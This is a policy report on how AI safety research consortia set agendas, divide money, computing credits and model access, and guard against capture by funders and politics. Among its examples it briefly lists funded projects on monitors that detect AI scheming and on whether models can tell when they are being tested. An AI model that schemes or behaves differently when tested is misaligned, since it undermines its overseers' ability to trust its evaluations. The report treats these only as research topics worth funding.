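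Members are also unlikely to propose use cases about failures that arise between companies' systems, since no single company is responsible for them. A consortium could create such a use case by asking two members to test their systems together. For instance, a retailer's purchasing agent could negotiate with a supplier's sales agent built on another developer's model, while researchers look for failures that neither company could have produced alone.

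When the programme ended, its partners passed the methods and tools to a new body, the European Trustworthy AI Association. Other consortia could follow this example to avoid leaving software unmaintained, as happened in the EU's cybersecurity programme.

### Ranking projects by what the consortium would add

All six procedures can lead a consortium to pay for research that companies would have done anyway. Companies often fund work on the urgent problems that members vote for and the important ones that experts recommend. A founder can correct for this by estimating how much of the value of research in each area would be lost without the consortium.

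In this invented example, each research area is given a value to society out of 100. The consortium adds the part of that value that companies would not deliver on their own. Weight security has a value of 90, and companies would deliver half of it, so the consortium adds 45.

| Area | Value to society | Share firms would fund anyway | Value added | Value added if the share is 10 points higher or lower |
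|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection defence | 100 | 80% | 20 | 10–30 |
| Securing weights | 90 | 50% | 45 | 36–54 |
| Evaluation methods | 80 | 40% | 48 | 40–56 |
| Multi-agent failures | 60 | 10% | 54 | 48–60 |

Ranking the areas by how much value the consortium would add, rather than by their total value, reverses the order. Multi-agent failures, which matter least in total, come first because hardly anyone else would pay to study them, while prompt-injection defence, the most valuable area, comes last because customers already push developers to provide it.

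The order at the top of the new ranking could easily change. If companies would fund 30% of the work on multi-agent failures instead of 10%, that area's value added drops from 54 to 42 and it falls from first place to third. Prompt-injection defence stays last unless the companies' share falls from 80% to 55% or below. In the last column of the table, the ranges for the top three areas overlap, while the range for prompt injection is well below them. With estimates this rough, the members could reasonably leave prompt injection to companies and stop arguing about the order of the other three.

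Consortium members should consider costs before dividing the money. Suppose the work on multi-agent failures would add 54 points and cost $15 million, while the work on evaluation methods would add 48 points and cost $6 million. The consortium would gain 3.6 points per million dollars from the first and 8 from the second, so evaluation methods would be the better use of money even though they add less in total.

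The areas are also too broad to treat as single items. Companies have reason to test whether a product works for customers, but less reason to look for abilities that might delay its release. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers may even have an incentive to understate what a model can do in order to meet regulations. So a consortium might skip most tests of ordinary reliability and still fund tests for hidden abilities.

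The hardest part is getting honest estimates of what companies would research on their own. A company may claim it would never do some research, hoping others will pay for it, or claim the work is already under way, hoping to keep the subject to itself. An outside administrator could ask each company in confidence how many people now work on each area, then give the members only a rough range, so that they don't see competitors' budgets. The administrator could also reuse the NSF evaluators' question, which asks specifically whether a member would have done the same project within a couple of years. If a member says no and then turns out to have a team on the problem, the administrator can give its next answers less weight.

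The four areas happen to rank in the same order by value added as in the expert survey. This doesn't support the value-added numbers, which are invented, and the survey did not ask what companies would fund. The two methods could still work well together, with researchers estimating the value to society and companies confidentially supplying the share.

### Trade-offs in the plan

Members who pay annual fees tend to want annual results, so a consortium that puts all its projects to one vote will probably end up with mostly short ones. Long-term research therefore needs its own money and its own reviewers. O'Brien and colleagues similarly separate shorter projects from longer ones. They recommend spending up to $10 million within two years on independent tests of dangerous abilities, tools for overseeing AI, and test environments for multiple agents, and more than $10 million over two to five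 years on supply-chain security and confidential computing. A consortium might set aside 30% of its budget for the longer work and guarantee each team four years of funding. Reviewers could ask each year what the team had learned and whether the question was still worth answering, without expecting a product.

A long list of topics pleases more members but leaves less money for each topic. If a consortium divides $10 million among 20 topics, each gets $500,000, which might pay for a couple of researchers and some computing power for a year. Four topics would get $2.5 million each, but the members could easily pick the wrong four. Starting broadly and then narrowing down is often better. The consortium could spend $3 million on 15 six-month projects at $200,000 each, then divide the other $7 million among the three or four that worked best. The members should agree on what counts as success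 before the first projects start, because otherwise each will defend its own project.

Researchers need a stable plan to hire people and finish long experiments, but the threats they study can change within months. The Singapore agenda gained a new main section after only 13 months, and the chipmakers' shared timetable for larger wafers misled the suppliers who trusted it. In Issues in Science and Technology, Mowery warned that SEMATECH's flexibility, though helpful, may be hard to reconcile with public oversight because auditors want to compare results with the original plan.

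A consortium can revise some parts of its research plan more often than others. It might keep a question such as "do these tests predict failures in use?" for three years, but let members change the models and test methods at meetings twice a year. It could also leave 15% of the budget unassigned for unforeseen problems. Students and staff already at work would keep their funding until the next milestone, even if the members had lost interest. To satisfy auditors, the consortium could publish each change and the reason for it, and keep the old plan available.

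Procedures that reward agreement put unusual ideas at a disadvantage. Suppose six members rate two projects from 1 to 5. All six give the first project a 3, while three give the second a 5 and three give it a 1. Both average 3, but the second has strong supporters who may know something the others don't. In the expert survey, for example, respondents disagreed most about designing AI systems whose safety can be formally verified. Twelve people rated the area, and it ranked 45th, behind many areas that nobody felt strongly about.

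A consortium can protect projects that lose the main vote by reserving perhaps 10–15% of its budget for them. To keep members from using the reserve for private contract work, the consortium could require each project to receive top ratings from two different kinds of member, such as a company and a university. An outside reviewer would check that the team was competent, but the majority would have no veto. Before the work begins, the members who opposed it could write down what result would change their minds, and the team could make that result its first milestone.

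## Dividing money, computing power and access to models

Few AI programmes publish enough to show how they divided money, computing power and model access among projects once members had agreed on what to study. The best documented is the Alignment Project, a grant programme that the UK's AI Security Institute runs with companies, charities and other governments.

### The Alignment Project from call to award

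The AI Security Institute opened its call on 30 July 2025 with a £15 million fund. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences among the first backers. Grants would typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing power from Amazon. Applicants had to work on one of two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. According to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute deliberately favoured topics that it thinks AI safety researchers underrate.

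The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* sets out the selection process:

1. Applicants send a short expression of interest, in this round by 10 September.
2. The institute checks that they are eligible and judges each idea on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.
3. Each shortlisted team spends three or four weeks improving its plan and budget with a "research sponsor", an expert whom the institute assigns.
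4. A panel without the sponsors assesses the full applications. Each funder may also score them by its own criteria.
5. A selection board makes the final decisions.

The AI Security Institute keeps sponsors off the panel because they might favour teams they have helped. But sponsors judge the expressions of interest, and most applicants were rejected at that stage. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60. The original timetable allowed a week for the first sift, which would have meant reading more than 100 applications a day.

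New funders joined during the selection and raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant did not influence the selection process and only let the fund support more projects that experts had already vetted. At the average grant of £450,000, OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 projects, and all £12 million of late funding would pay for about 27. Late money is less likely to steer research than early money, because applicants have already written their proposals. A founder could limit donors' influence on the research by asking some of them to commit only after the review.

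The terms favour established institutions. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) promises to cover all eligible costs without matching money from applicants, but the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after receiving a progress report. A team that spends £40,000 a month has to find at least that much before its first payment. A university can do this easily, but a new non-profit may need an advance, which the institute offers only in exceptional cases. Most projects last between six months and two years, and the grants do not cover a full four-year doctorate. Companies may receive an investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant.

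Recipients also can't count on a second grant. The UK government announced the awards on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* and promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Funding the 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out would have cost about £18 million at the average grant size. Some presumably had serious flaws, but a new donor could start with that list instead of paying for another call for proposals.

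### Which subjects the grants went to

The institute's announcement does not break down the £27 million by research area. It mentions mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and describes three projects. Some recipients have also described their own projects. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* covers two projects, the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany has announced one, and the Canadian institute Amii has two and describes one of them in some detail.

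| Approach | Team | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics of training | Silverstein and Ganguli, Stanford | Can a different training method make it easier to predict which solution a model settles on? |
| Mathematics of training | Van Roy, Stanford | How can training produce a system that poses catastrophic risk? |
| Economics | Bergemann, Yale, and Morris, MIT | Which rules, incentives and limits on memory lead AI systems to behave well? |
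| Human preferences | Duchi, Van Roy and Johari, Stanford | What data do agents need to reflect people's honest preferences? |
| System design | LawZero | Can one component propose hypotheses while another, with little drive to act, checks them? |
| Testing | ELLIS Institute | Can models tell when someone is testing them? |
| Correction in use | Kong, Amii | Can a statistical method correct bad behaviour while a model keeps learning? |

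At least three of these seven projects are mainly theoretical. Respondents to the expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues ranked the mathematical analysis of how training finds good solutions last among 76 areas, yet Silverstein and Ganguli's project fits that description almost exactly. This is consistent with the institute's aim of funding underrated work. The survey's ranking also reflected the chance of quick progress, and a fund looking for unusual ideas can reasonably accept a lower chance. Seven examples out of 60 are too few to show the overall balance, especially as the institute picked three of them to illustrate its range.

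The call itself may have pushed applicants towards certain subjects. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes some areas in much more detail than others. It warns that the level of detail mostly reflects what the institute and its collaborators have worked on so far, not how important an area is. Applicants may still find it easier to write a good proposal for an area where the problems are already listed. A funder that wants proposals on new subjects should describe them as fully as the familiar ones.

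The awards also differ a lot in what they cover. The ELLIS grant supports five full-time researchers for two years. Kong and a colleague at Amii each receive specialised computing resources and $165,000 for one year, with an option to extend for another.

### The AI Safety Fund's two rounds

The AI Safety Fund is smaller, but its projects can be roughly sorted by subject from their titles. Its donors include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations. In late 2024 the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content (text, images and video made by AI). The Frontier Model Forum lists the 11 winners but not the size of each grant. The table groups them by subject and uses the average grant of about $473,000 as an estimate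 for each.

| Subject | Grants | Rough total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 4 | $1.9 million | Monitors that detect scheming; oversight of networks of agents |
| Biosecurity | 3 | $1.4 million | Detecting dangerous proteins designed to escape notice |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | $1.4 million | Comparing people's performance with and without AI tools |
| Resistance to attack in general | 1 | $0.5 million | Measuring the gap between a model's safeguards and its attackers |
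| Synthetic content | 0 | None | |

No title mentions synthetic content, although the fund had asked for proposals on it. The proposals may have been weak, or reviewers may have found other subjects more urgent. Two of the agent projects study groups of agents. If each received the average grant, they received less than $1 million together. No title concerns protecting model weights.

The two rounds used about $9.2 million of the fund's $12 million. That leaves at most $2.8 million, enough for six grants of average size before administrative costs. The Forum intends to spend the remainder on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety and security research. The fund was close to a one-off because its design includes no way to replenish it.

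### Public and philanthropic money at the NSF

The US National Science Foundation combined public and private money in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it launched in 2023 with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. The partners planned to spend $20 million, and the first awards, in October 2023, came to $10.9 million.

The call required researchers to state a safety property precisely and support it with a mathematical proof or rigorous analysis and experiments. They also had to consider hazards that nobody had predicted, because a good score on a fixed set of test cases is weak evidence of how a system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. These requirements suit systems with a clear definition of failure, such as a controller that must keep a power grid within its limits. They are harder to meet for a chatbot, since "never mislead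 the user" has no agreed mathematical form. The first awards included work on power systems and autonomous machines as well as on generative AI.

Compared with a company fund, the arrangement gave researchers an established public reviewer and donors with no products to protect. But it did not oblige any company to supply models or usage records, so it was better suited to funding work on methods than studies of how the leading systems fail.

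### Choosing an instrument

Kraprayoon recommends matching the form of funding to the technology's maturity. A new idea needs a little money quickly, while a well-understood engineering problem may need a large team for years.

| Instrument | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small fast grant | A few months' work would show whether an idea deserves more | Too small to build or maintain anything large |
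| Milestone contract | The parties can describe each result in advance | Teams hesitate to change direction |
| Matched funding | Companies expect to use the result | Companies' choices decide where public money goes |
| Prize | Success is easy to verify and many approaches might work | Entrants pay for their own attempts |
| Focused research organisation | The problem needs engineers working together for several years | One project can use up the whole budget |

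Kraprayoon points to two NSF schemes for fast grants, EAGER and RAPID, which programme staff can approve without the usual outside reviews. The British AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund awards grants of similar size, from £50,000 to £200,000. The timetable in the institute's *Grants* implies a decision roughly eight to ten weeks after an application. Applicants should offer research that would not otherwise happen. This condition is sensible, but the institute can enforce it only by asking what else the team is working on and who pays for it.

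Prizes look cheap to a sponsor because it pays only for success, but entrants weigh their likely winnings against their costs. A £1 million prize with ten evenly matched teams is worth £100,000 to each on average. A team that expects to spend £200,000 should stay out unless it gains something else, such as publicity or a product. The sponsor could give promising entrants £50,000 each at the start, which would help poorer teams enter but would also mean paying for some failures.

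A focused research organisation is a temporary non-profit that works on one technical problem, with full-time scientists and engineers and a budget usually in the tens of millions of dollars. Universities are poorly suited to such projects because students need their own publications and can't earn a doctorate by maintaining software. Kraprayoon suggests using a focused research organisation to build secure environments for the largest AI training runs.

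A problem can move from one funding instrument to another. For example, in weight security, a fast grant could pay a university to check whether a new attack on protected chips works. If it does, a milestone contract could pay a supplier to build a defence and an outside laboratory to attack it. Hiring 30 engineers to make the defence work across a whole data centre would make sense only if the contract succeeded.

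### What donated credits are worth

Companies often contribute credits, which researchers exchange for computing time or the use of a model. The largest recent example is the AI Biosecurity Lab, a non-profit that the British government announced in October 2026 to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) values the lab's total backing at up to £300 million. The government is providing £100 million of this as funding. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

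Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the companies' share is not cash and that the government gave no period for spending its own £100 million. Stan also noted a pledge by Nvidia of $250 million in computing power for British AI safety research. The government did not explain how anyone had valued the companies' promises, and the method can change the figure several times over. Take an invented donation of credits that would cost £100 million at list price:

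| Measure | Value | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| List price | £100 million | Publicity |
| Price a large customer would negotiate | £70 million | Comparing the gift with a purchase |
| Developer's cost of providing the service | £40 million | Judging how much the company gives up |
| Cash the laboratory would have spent on the same service | £25 million | Planning the research budget |

The developer's cost could be lower still if researchers used chips that would otherwise stand idle. The last figure is low because a laboratory with £100 million in cash would also hire people and buy equipment. US federal grant rules require records to support the value of donated supplies and limit it to fair market value, which would suggest £70 million here. A consortium could adopt that rule for its accounts and use the lowest figure when deciding how many projects it can afford. It should also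 count credits only when researchers use them, since unused credits may expire.

Access to an unreleased model has no market price, so any value in pounds would be a guess. A consortium should instead list the access separately and state how many researchers, queries and weeks it covers.

### How credits steer research

Cash can pay for almost any kind of research, but credits pay only for what the donor provides. Suppose a team can have £450,000 in cash, or £150,000 in cash and £300,000 in credits for one developer's models. With cash, it could hire three researchers for a year at £100,000 each and keep £150,000 for computing on any system. With the mixed package, it could hire one researcher, who would have enough credits for a very large number of queries. A mathematician would have little use for the credits. An experimenter would probably study the donor's models even if a competitor's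 models failed more often.

Giving outside researchers credits fits poorly with OpenAI's own view of who should do which research. OpenAI argues that companies are well placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, for which companies often have no advantage. By that reasoning, outsiders mostly need salaries, which OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project can pay for. Credits draw outsiders towards the experiments that companies can do more easily themselves.

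Assurance is a partial exception, since outside tests are meant to be run by someone other than the developer. Researchers then need access to the developer's system, and if the model is unreleased, money cannot buy that access when the company refuses. The company therefore has more influence than a donor who gives the same nominal amount in cash. It can decide which version researchers see and when access ends, unless the contract settles those points.

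A consortium can accept credits and still weaken this influence by collecting them from several developers and letting teams choose among them after reviewers approve a project. Credits for rented chips also give teams more freedom than credits for a particular model, since a team can use the chips to run any model whose weights are public. The Alignment Project offers both kinds, and its computing budget draws on Amazon and other providers. The consortium should also reserve enough cash to pay someone to analyse the results.

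### A worked example of matching

Matching makes a public fund look larger, but it can leave some topics with no money. Suppose a government has £10 million, and companies take up all the matching money it offers. If it matches company money pound for pound, and only on topics the companies pick, the total is £20 million, but topics that no company will pay for get nothing. If it uses half the fund for matching and keeps the rest for those topics, the total is £15 million, of which they get £5 million.

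| | Whole fund matched | Half kept unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Public money on companies' topics | £10 million | £5 million |
| Company money | £10 million | £5 million |
| Public money on other topics | £0 | £5 million |
| Total the government can announce | £20 million | £15 million |
| New research, if companies would have spent 80% of their share anyway | £12 million | £11 million |

If companies would have spent £8 million of their £10 million on the same work anyway, full matching adds £12 million of new research and the divided fund adds £11 million. The difference is then £1 million, rather than the £5 million it appears to be. Of the divided fund's £11 million, £5 million goes to neglected topics, such as failures among agents from different developers. By choosing the divided fund, the government would give up £6 million of new research on companies' topics to get that £5 million.

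Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the neglected research is worth. Let f be the share of company money that companies would have spent anyway, and v the value of a pound of research on neglected topics, compared with a pound on the companies' topics. In millions, full matching is worth 20 − 10f and the divided fund is worth 10 − 5f + 5v. The divided fund is better if

v > 2 − f.

If all the company money is new (f = 0), a pound spent on neglected topics has to be worth more than twice as much as a pound spent on the companies' topics. If the companies would have spent 80% of it anyway, that threshold falls to 1.2 times.

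The formula assumes that the public half of each project always pays for extra work, which can overstate the benefit of matching. If a company would have paid for the whole project anyway, it can use the public money to cut its own spending, and the match adds nothing. Matching in credits has a similar effect, because credits can cost a developer less than their list price. If they cost 40p for each pound of list price, a £10 million match costs the developer £4 million, so under a nominal one-to-one match the public spends £2.50 for each pound the developer spends.

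There is still a good argument for some matching. Officials and academics find it hard to judge from a proposal whether a company intends to use the result, but one that puts in its own cash probably does. The government can keep that signal and make neglected topics more attractive by paying a larger share of their cost. If it offered £3 for every pound companies spent on research into groups of agents, £4.5 million of public money would require only £1.5 million from companies. If companies still refused, the government could pay for the whole project and ask them only for access.

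### What these sums can buy

Training a leading model costs far more than most of these programmes have. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware and energy for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $40 million. They found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had been multiplying by about 2.4 each year and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. The Alignment Project's entire £27 million fund, which is spread over 60 projects, is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, slightly less than the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

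The money goes much further on people. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, £27 million would pay for 270 years of work, while the AI Security Institute has a little over 100 technical staff. An average grant of £450,000 could pay three researchers for a year and leave £150,000 for computing. At an assumed £2 an hour for each AI chip, that would pay for about 100 chips for a month. A team could use them to run a large model with public weights, retrain it on a modest amount of new data, or examine its internal workings. The team could also design a test, look for jailbreaks or develop a theory.

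Grants of this size can't pay for a comparison of two training methods at full scale. If a leading training run costs $1 billion, an experiment at one hundredth of that would cost $10 million, and the Alignment Project could afford three of them and nothing else. This matters most for research on making models safe through better training, such as Silverstein and Ganguli's, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the team can't test that alone. A researcher with a new jailbreak, by contrast, can try it on the largest public models for the price of a few thousand queries.

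A finished system for protecting weights against a determined government is also out of reach. A grant could pay a few engineers to find a flaw in a protected chip, but building and testing a secure data centre would need something closer to a focused research organisation, with suppliers willing to change their products. The survey respondents gave weight security a low score for what $10 million could achieve, and the AI Safety Fund's whole budget was only slightly larger.

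A company might contribute most to research on training methods by promising to retest the most successful ones at a scale no grant can pay for. A consortium could ask each developer to reserve a small share of its experimental computing for these trials, say two a year. An outside panel would choose the methods from finished projects, and the developer would report whether each one still worked at the larger scale.

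## Protecting the agenda from funders, politics and secrecy

Agenda capture happens when a shared research programme comes to serve one funder's interests over its stated purpose. A funder can cause this without choosing any projects, by shaping the call for proposals, rewriting the programme's purpose or deciding which results the public sees. Capture is hard to prove, as it was when SEMATECH changed its agenda.

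### Amazon and the Fairness in AI programme

In March 2019 the NSF and Amazon announced that each would contribute up to $10 million over three years for university research on fairness in AI. Two months earlier, the researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had reported that Amazon's face-analysis software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong about 31% of the time. Amazon disputed their methods. Amazon was therefore helping to fund research on a fault that outsiders had just reported in its own product.

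The NSF kept Amazon out of selecting proposals. Outside experts reviewed them through the agency's ordinary process, and NSF officials made the awards. The advantages were that researchers could get about twice as much money for the same public contribution, and that Amazon could not reward its friends or block its critics.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, objected to the NSF's programme with Amazon in a 2019 Nature article, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*. He worried less about individual awards than about companies framing the research on how their own products affect society. He put the programme at $7.6 million, or 0.03% of Amazon's research spending in 2018. He argued that for this small sum the NSF lent Amazon the legitimacy of its review process and weakened public research as a counterweight to industry.

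Separate selection doesn't resolve this objection, because the NSF and Amazon had settled on the subject before anyone applied. The call listed topics such as explaining a system's decisions, reducing bias and checking that a system is fair. These topics are useful, but they mostly assume that someone will deploy the system. A proposal to study whether police should use face recognition at all would probably have been harder to fit to the call.

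A public funder can reduce this kind of influence by writing and publishing the call before it approaches any company, and by refusing money tied to particular topics. Some of the Alignment Project's donors, for example, joined after its call had gone out. A company may still decline to support a call it dislikes, so the funder also needs enough money of its own to go ahead without corporate support.

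### Whether company money changes what researchers study

Company money is common in university AI research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of the 149 whose funding they could trace, about 52% had received money from large technology companies. Those professors have a reason to care what the companies think, but the figure doesn't show whether any of them changed their work.

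*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) compared the topics of company and university papers. Companies covered a narrower range, concentrating on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on the ethics of AI and its uses in health. The comparison covers research that companies do themselves, so it is only weak evidence of what they might encourage others to study.

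Medicine has more direct evidence. Fabbri and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 studies, mostly in health-related fields, of how corporate sponsors influence research agendas, and found that sponsored research tended to favour products and activities companies could sell. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored drug and device studies were about a third more likely than other studies to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product.

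Even these studies can't fully separate the effect of company money from researchers' existing preferences, because those who already like commercial topics are more likely to apply for it. A more informative study would compare applicants who narrowly won a company-backed grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see whether their research topics diverge over the next few years. The evidence so far justifies protecting the call for proposals from company influence, but it is too weak to justify refusing company money altogether.

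### How the US consortium's purpose changed

A government that runs a consortium can change the consortium's purpose openly. NIST published a notice when it set up its consortium in November 2023 and another when it renamed the consortium in May 2026. The table compares the original notice with the summary of the new one from NIST (2026), its announcement of the change and its current page for applicants.

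| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the new measurements should promote | "Development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" | In May, "the development and use of AI"; in October, "the development of super intelligence" |
| Authority | President Biden's order on safe AI; NIST's own risk framework | A 2020 AI law; President Trump's order on removing barriers to AI; the AI Action Plan |
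| Named risks | Harmful capabilities in general; insecure or untrustworthy models; fake digital content | Chemical and biological threats; misinformation; leaks of sensitive information; faulty reasoning; attacks on AI systems |
| American technology | Support for US work on standards | Promoting the use of AI developed in the US |
| Openness | The work will be "open and transparent" | The October page no longer includes this promise |
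| Expertise wanted from members | 17 areas | 11 areas |

The change is clearest in the list of expertise. NIST removed seven areas: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), teamwork between people and AI, and methods that combine social and technical research. It added one, security vulnerabilities. A university group that studies how people misunderstand AI advice would have matched the 2023 list easily, but would now have to present its work as psychometrics or testing.

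Some of these changes came well before the new name. According to a March 2025 Wired report, republished as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST had sent members a new agreement that dropped safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills it expected. The agreement asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" and no longer mentioned tools for authenticating content. That last change may have been reversed, since PolicyRisk lists authenticating digital content among the focus areas of the 2026 notice.

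NIST presents the change as an expansion. In answers to members' questions, it says that much of the earlier work will continue and that the new name reflects wider goals, including standards, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption". Its announcement also called the reorganisation a step in its strategy for American technology leadership. NIST had limited choice, because the White House had told it in the AI Action Plan to convene the consortium to promote the development of AI, and to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, as NIST reported to its advisers in March 2026.

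The Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the government's testing centre in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the change by saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

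FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the consortium's new scope as part of a continuing trend away from safety. It also noted that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders could not tell what the members had done.

Both accounts are partly right. Safety research is no longer the consortium's stated purpose, but several of its subjects remain, including chemical and biological threats and even misinformation, a word the Action Plan called for removing from NIST's risk framework. The new focus areas also include securing AI data centres, which may help protect model weights. The main losses are in research on how AI affects people and society, which neither companies nor intelligence agencies have much reason to fund.

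The interruption may have done as much damage as the new wording. Members started work in January 2024, more than two years before the restart planned for August 2026. NIST did not explain in its announcements when or why the earlier work slowed. A company can reassign its engineers during such a gap, but a student who joined a task group in 2024 could have finished a master's degree before the restart.

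NIST's later switch to the term "super intelligence" did not change the research, but it could mislead people. A foreign university reading that members will build "a measurement science for super intelligence" might reasonably think the consortium is preparing for machines beyond human ability. NIST could prevent this by adding a one-sentence definition to the page.

Whether this counts as agenda capture is debatable. An elected government may change what public money is for, and this one announced the change and asked members to sign it. That is more honest than keeping the stated purpose and quietly funding something else. Members still had good reason to feel exposed, because they had committed staff to one purpose and could not stop NIST from replacing it.

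A consortium could protect its members by letting the government decide what new work to fund, but not what happens to work already commissioned. The agreement could fix the consortium's purpose for three years, require written reasons for any change, and let current projects finish and publish under the old terms. Funding from several governments would also help. The Alignment Project has British and Canadian backers, so a policy change in one country would not automatically end it.

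### CAISSI and the White House

The government's testing centre, CAISSI, has come under more direct political control. In November 2026 the Associated Press (AP) reported that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The AP's sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions.

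The news site The Information had reported a similar plan in October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

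Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects such as biological weapons, or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

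The second argument has some merit, because a finding can't protect anyone if no senior official reads it. The centre has also been unstable under the Commerce Department. It lost one director within days in April 2026 and the next within months, and the head of NIST has been running it on an acting basis. It was never fully independent either, since Lutnick, a political appointee, could rename it and restate its mission.

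None of these reports shows that an official has changed a test result. But the aims NIST listed for the centre in March 2026 give reason for concern whichever office is in charge, because they included supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad. Officials with that aim have an incentive to publicise weaknesses in Chinese models and say less about weaknesses in American ones. Even if much of the centre's work is accurate, the part it publishes could give a false comparison.

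Congress could reduce the risk by giving the director a fixed term, requiring technical staff to sign each finding, and requiring political officials to make any changes to findings in writing. A second tester would be a stronger check. CAISI already has an agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute. If both tested the same model and each could publish a summary without the other's permission, neither government could easily hide a bad result.

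### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

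The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the force had commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
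- biosecurity and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses
- control of models and accountability for them

The force also told AI developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, supports the idea. He argued in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that the US should lead in identifying AI threats, and that self-regulation can work, but only if the government and other affected groups take part. A high-level body can settle disputes between agencies that a small testing centre cannot.

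The choice of authors for the risk study is harder to defend. FASEB's *Washington Update* lists 13 people appointed to the council in March 2026, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and two executives from Oracle. Only one of the 13, the physicist John Martinis, comes from a university. These people know the technology and its supply chain well, but several run or helped found companies that strict rules on model control would affect. Kratsios also co-chairs the council, so under the reported plan the same official would oversee both the government's testers and the council assessing the risks.

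The cybersecurity agency CISA had no announced role in the force, and Geller reported in November that it was still missing from public discussion of the project. Its absence is notable because protecting critical infrastructure is part of the first area the council is studying. In March 2026 CISA was represented in a group of agencies that CAISSI leads on national security testing, so the government already had a way to include it.

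A study like this shapes research agendas as well as policy, because agencies often fund work described as urgent in such reports. The council could make its conclusions more credible by disclosing its members' relevant investments and having people without such interests write the section on model control. It could also publish CISA's comments alongside the final text. If 120 days is too short for this, outside reviewers could assess the report after publication but before agencies use it to set budgets.

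### What secrecy protects and what it hides

In June 2026, administration officials told the testing centre to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributed the news to the Wall Street Journal and described a dispute inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reported that the stated reason was national security. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August, and the Associated Press reported in November that publication had stopped.

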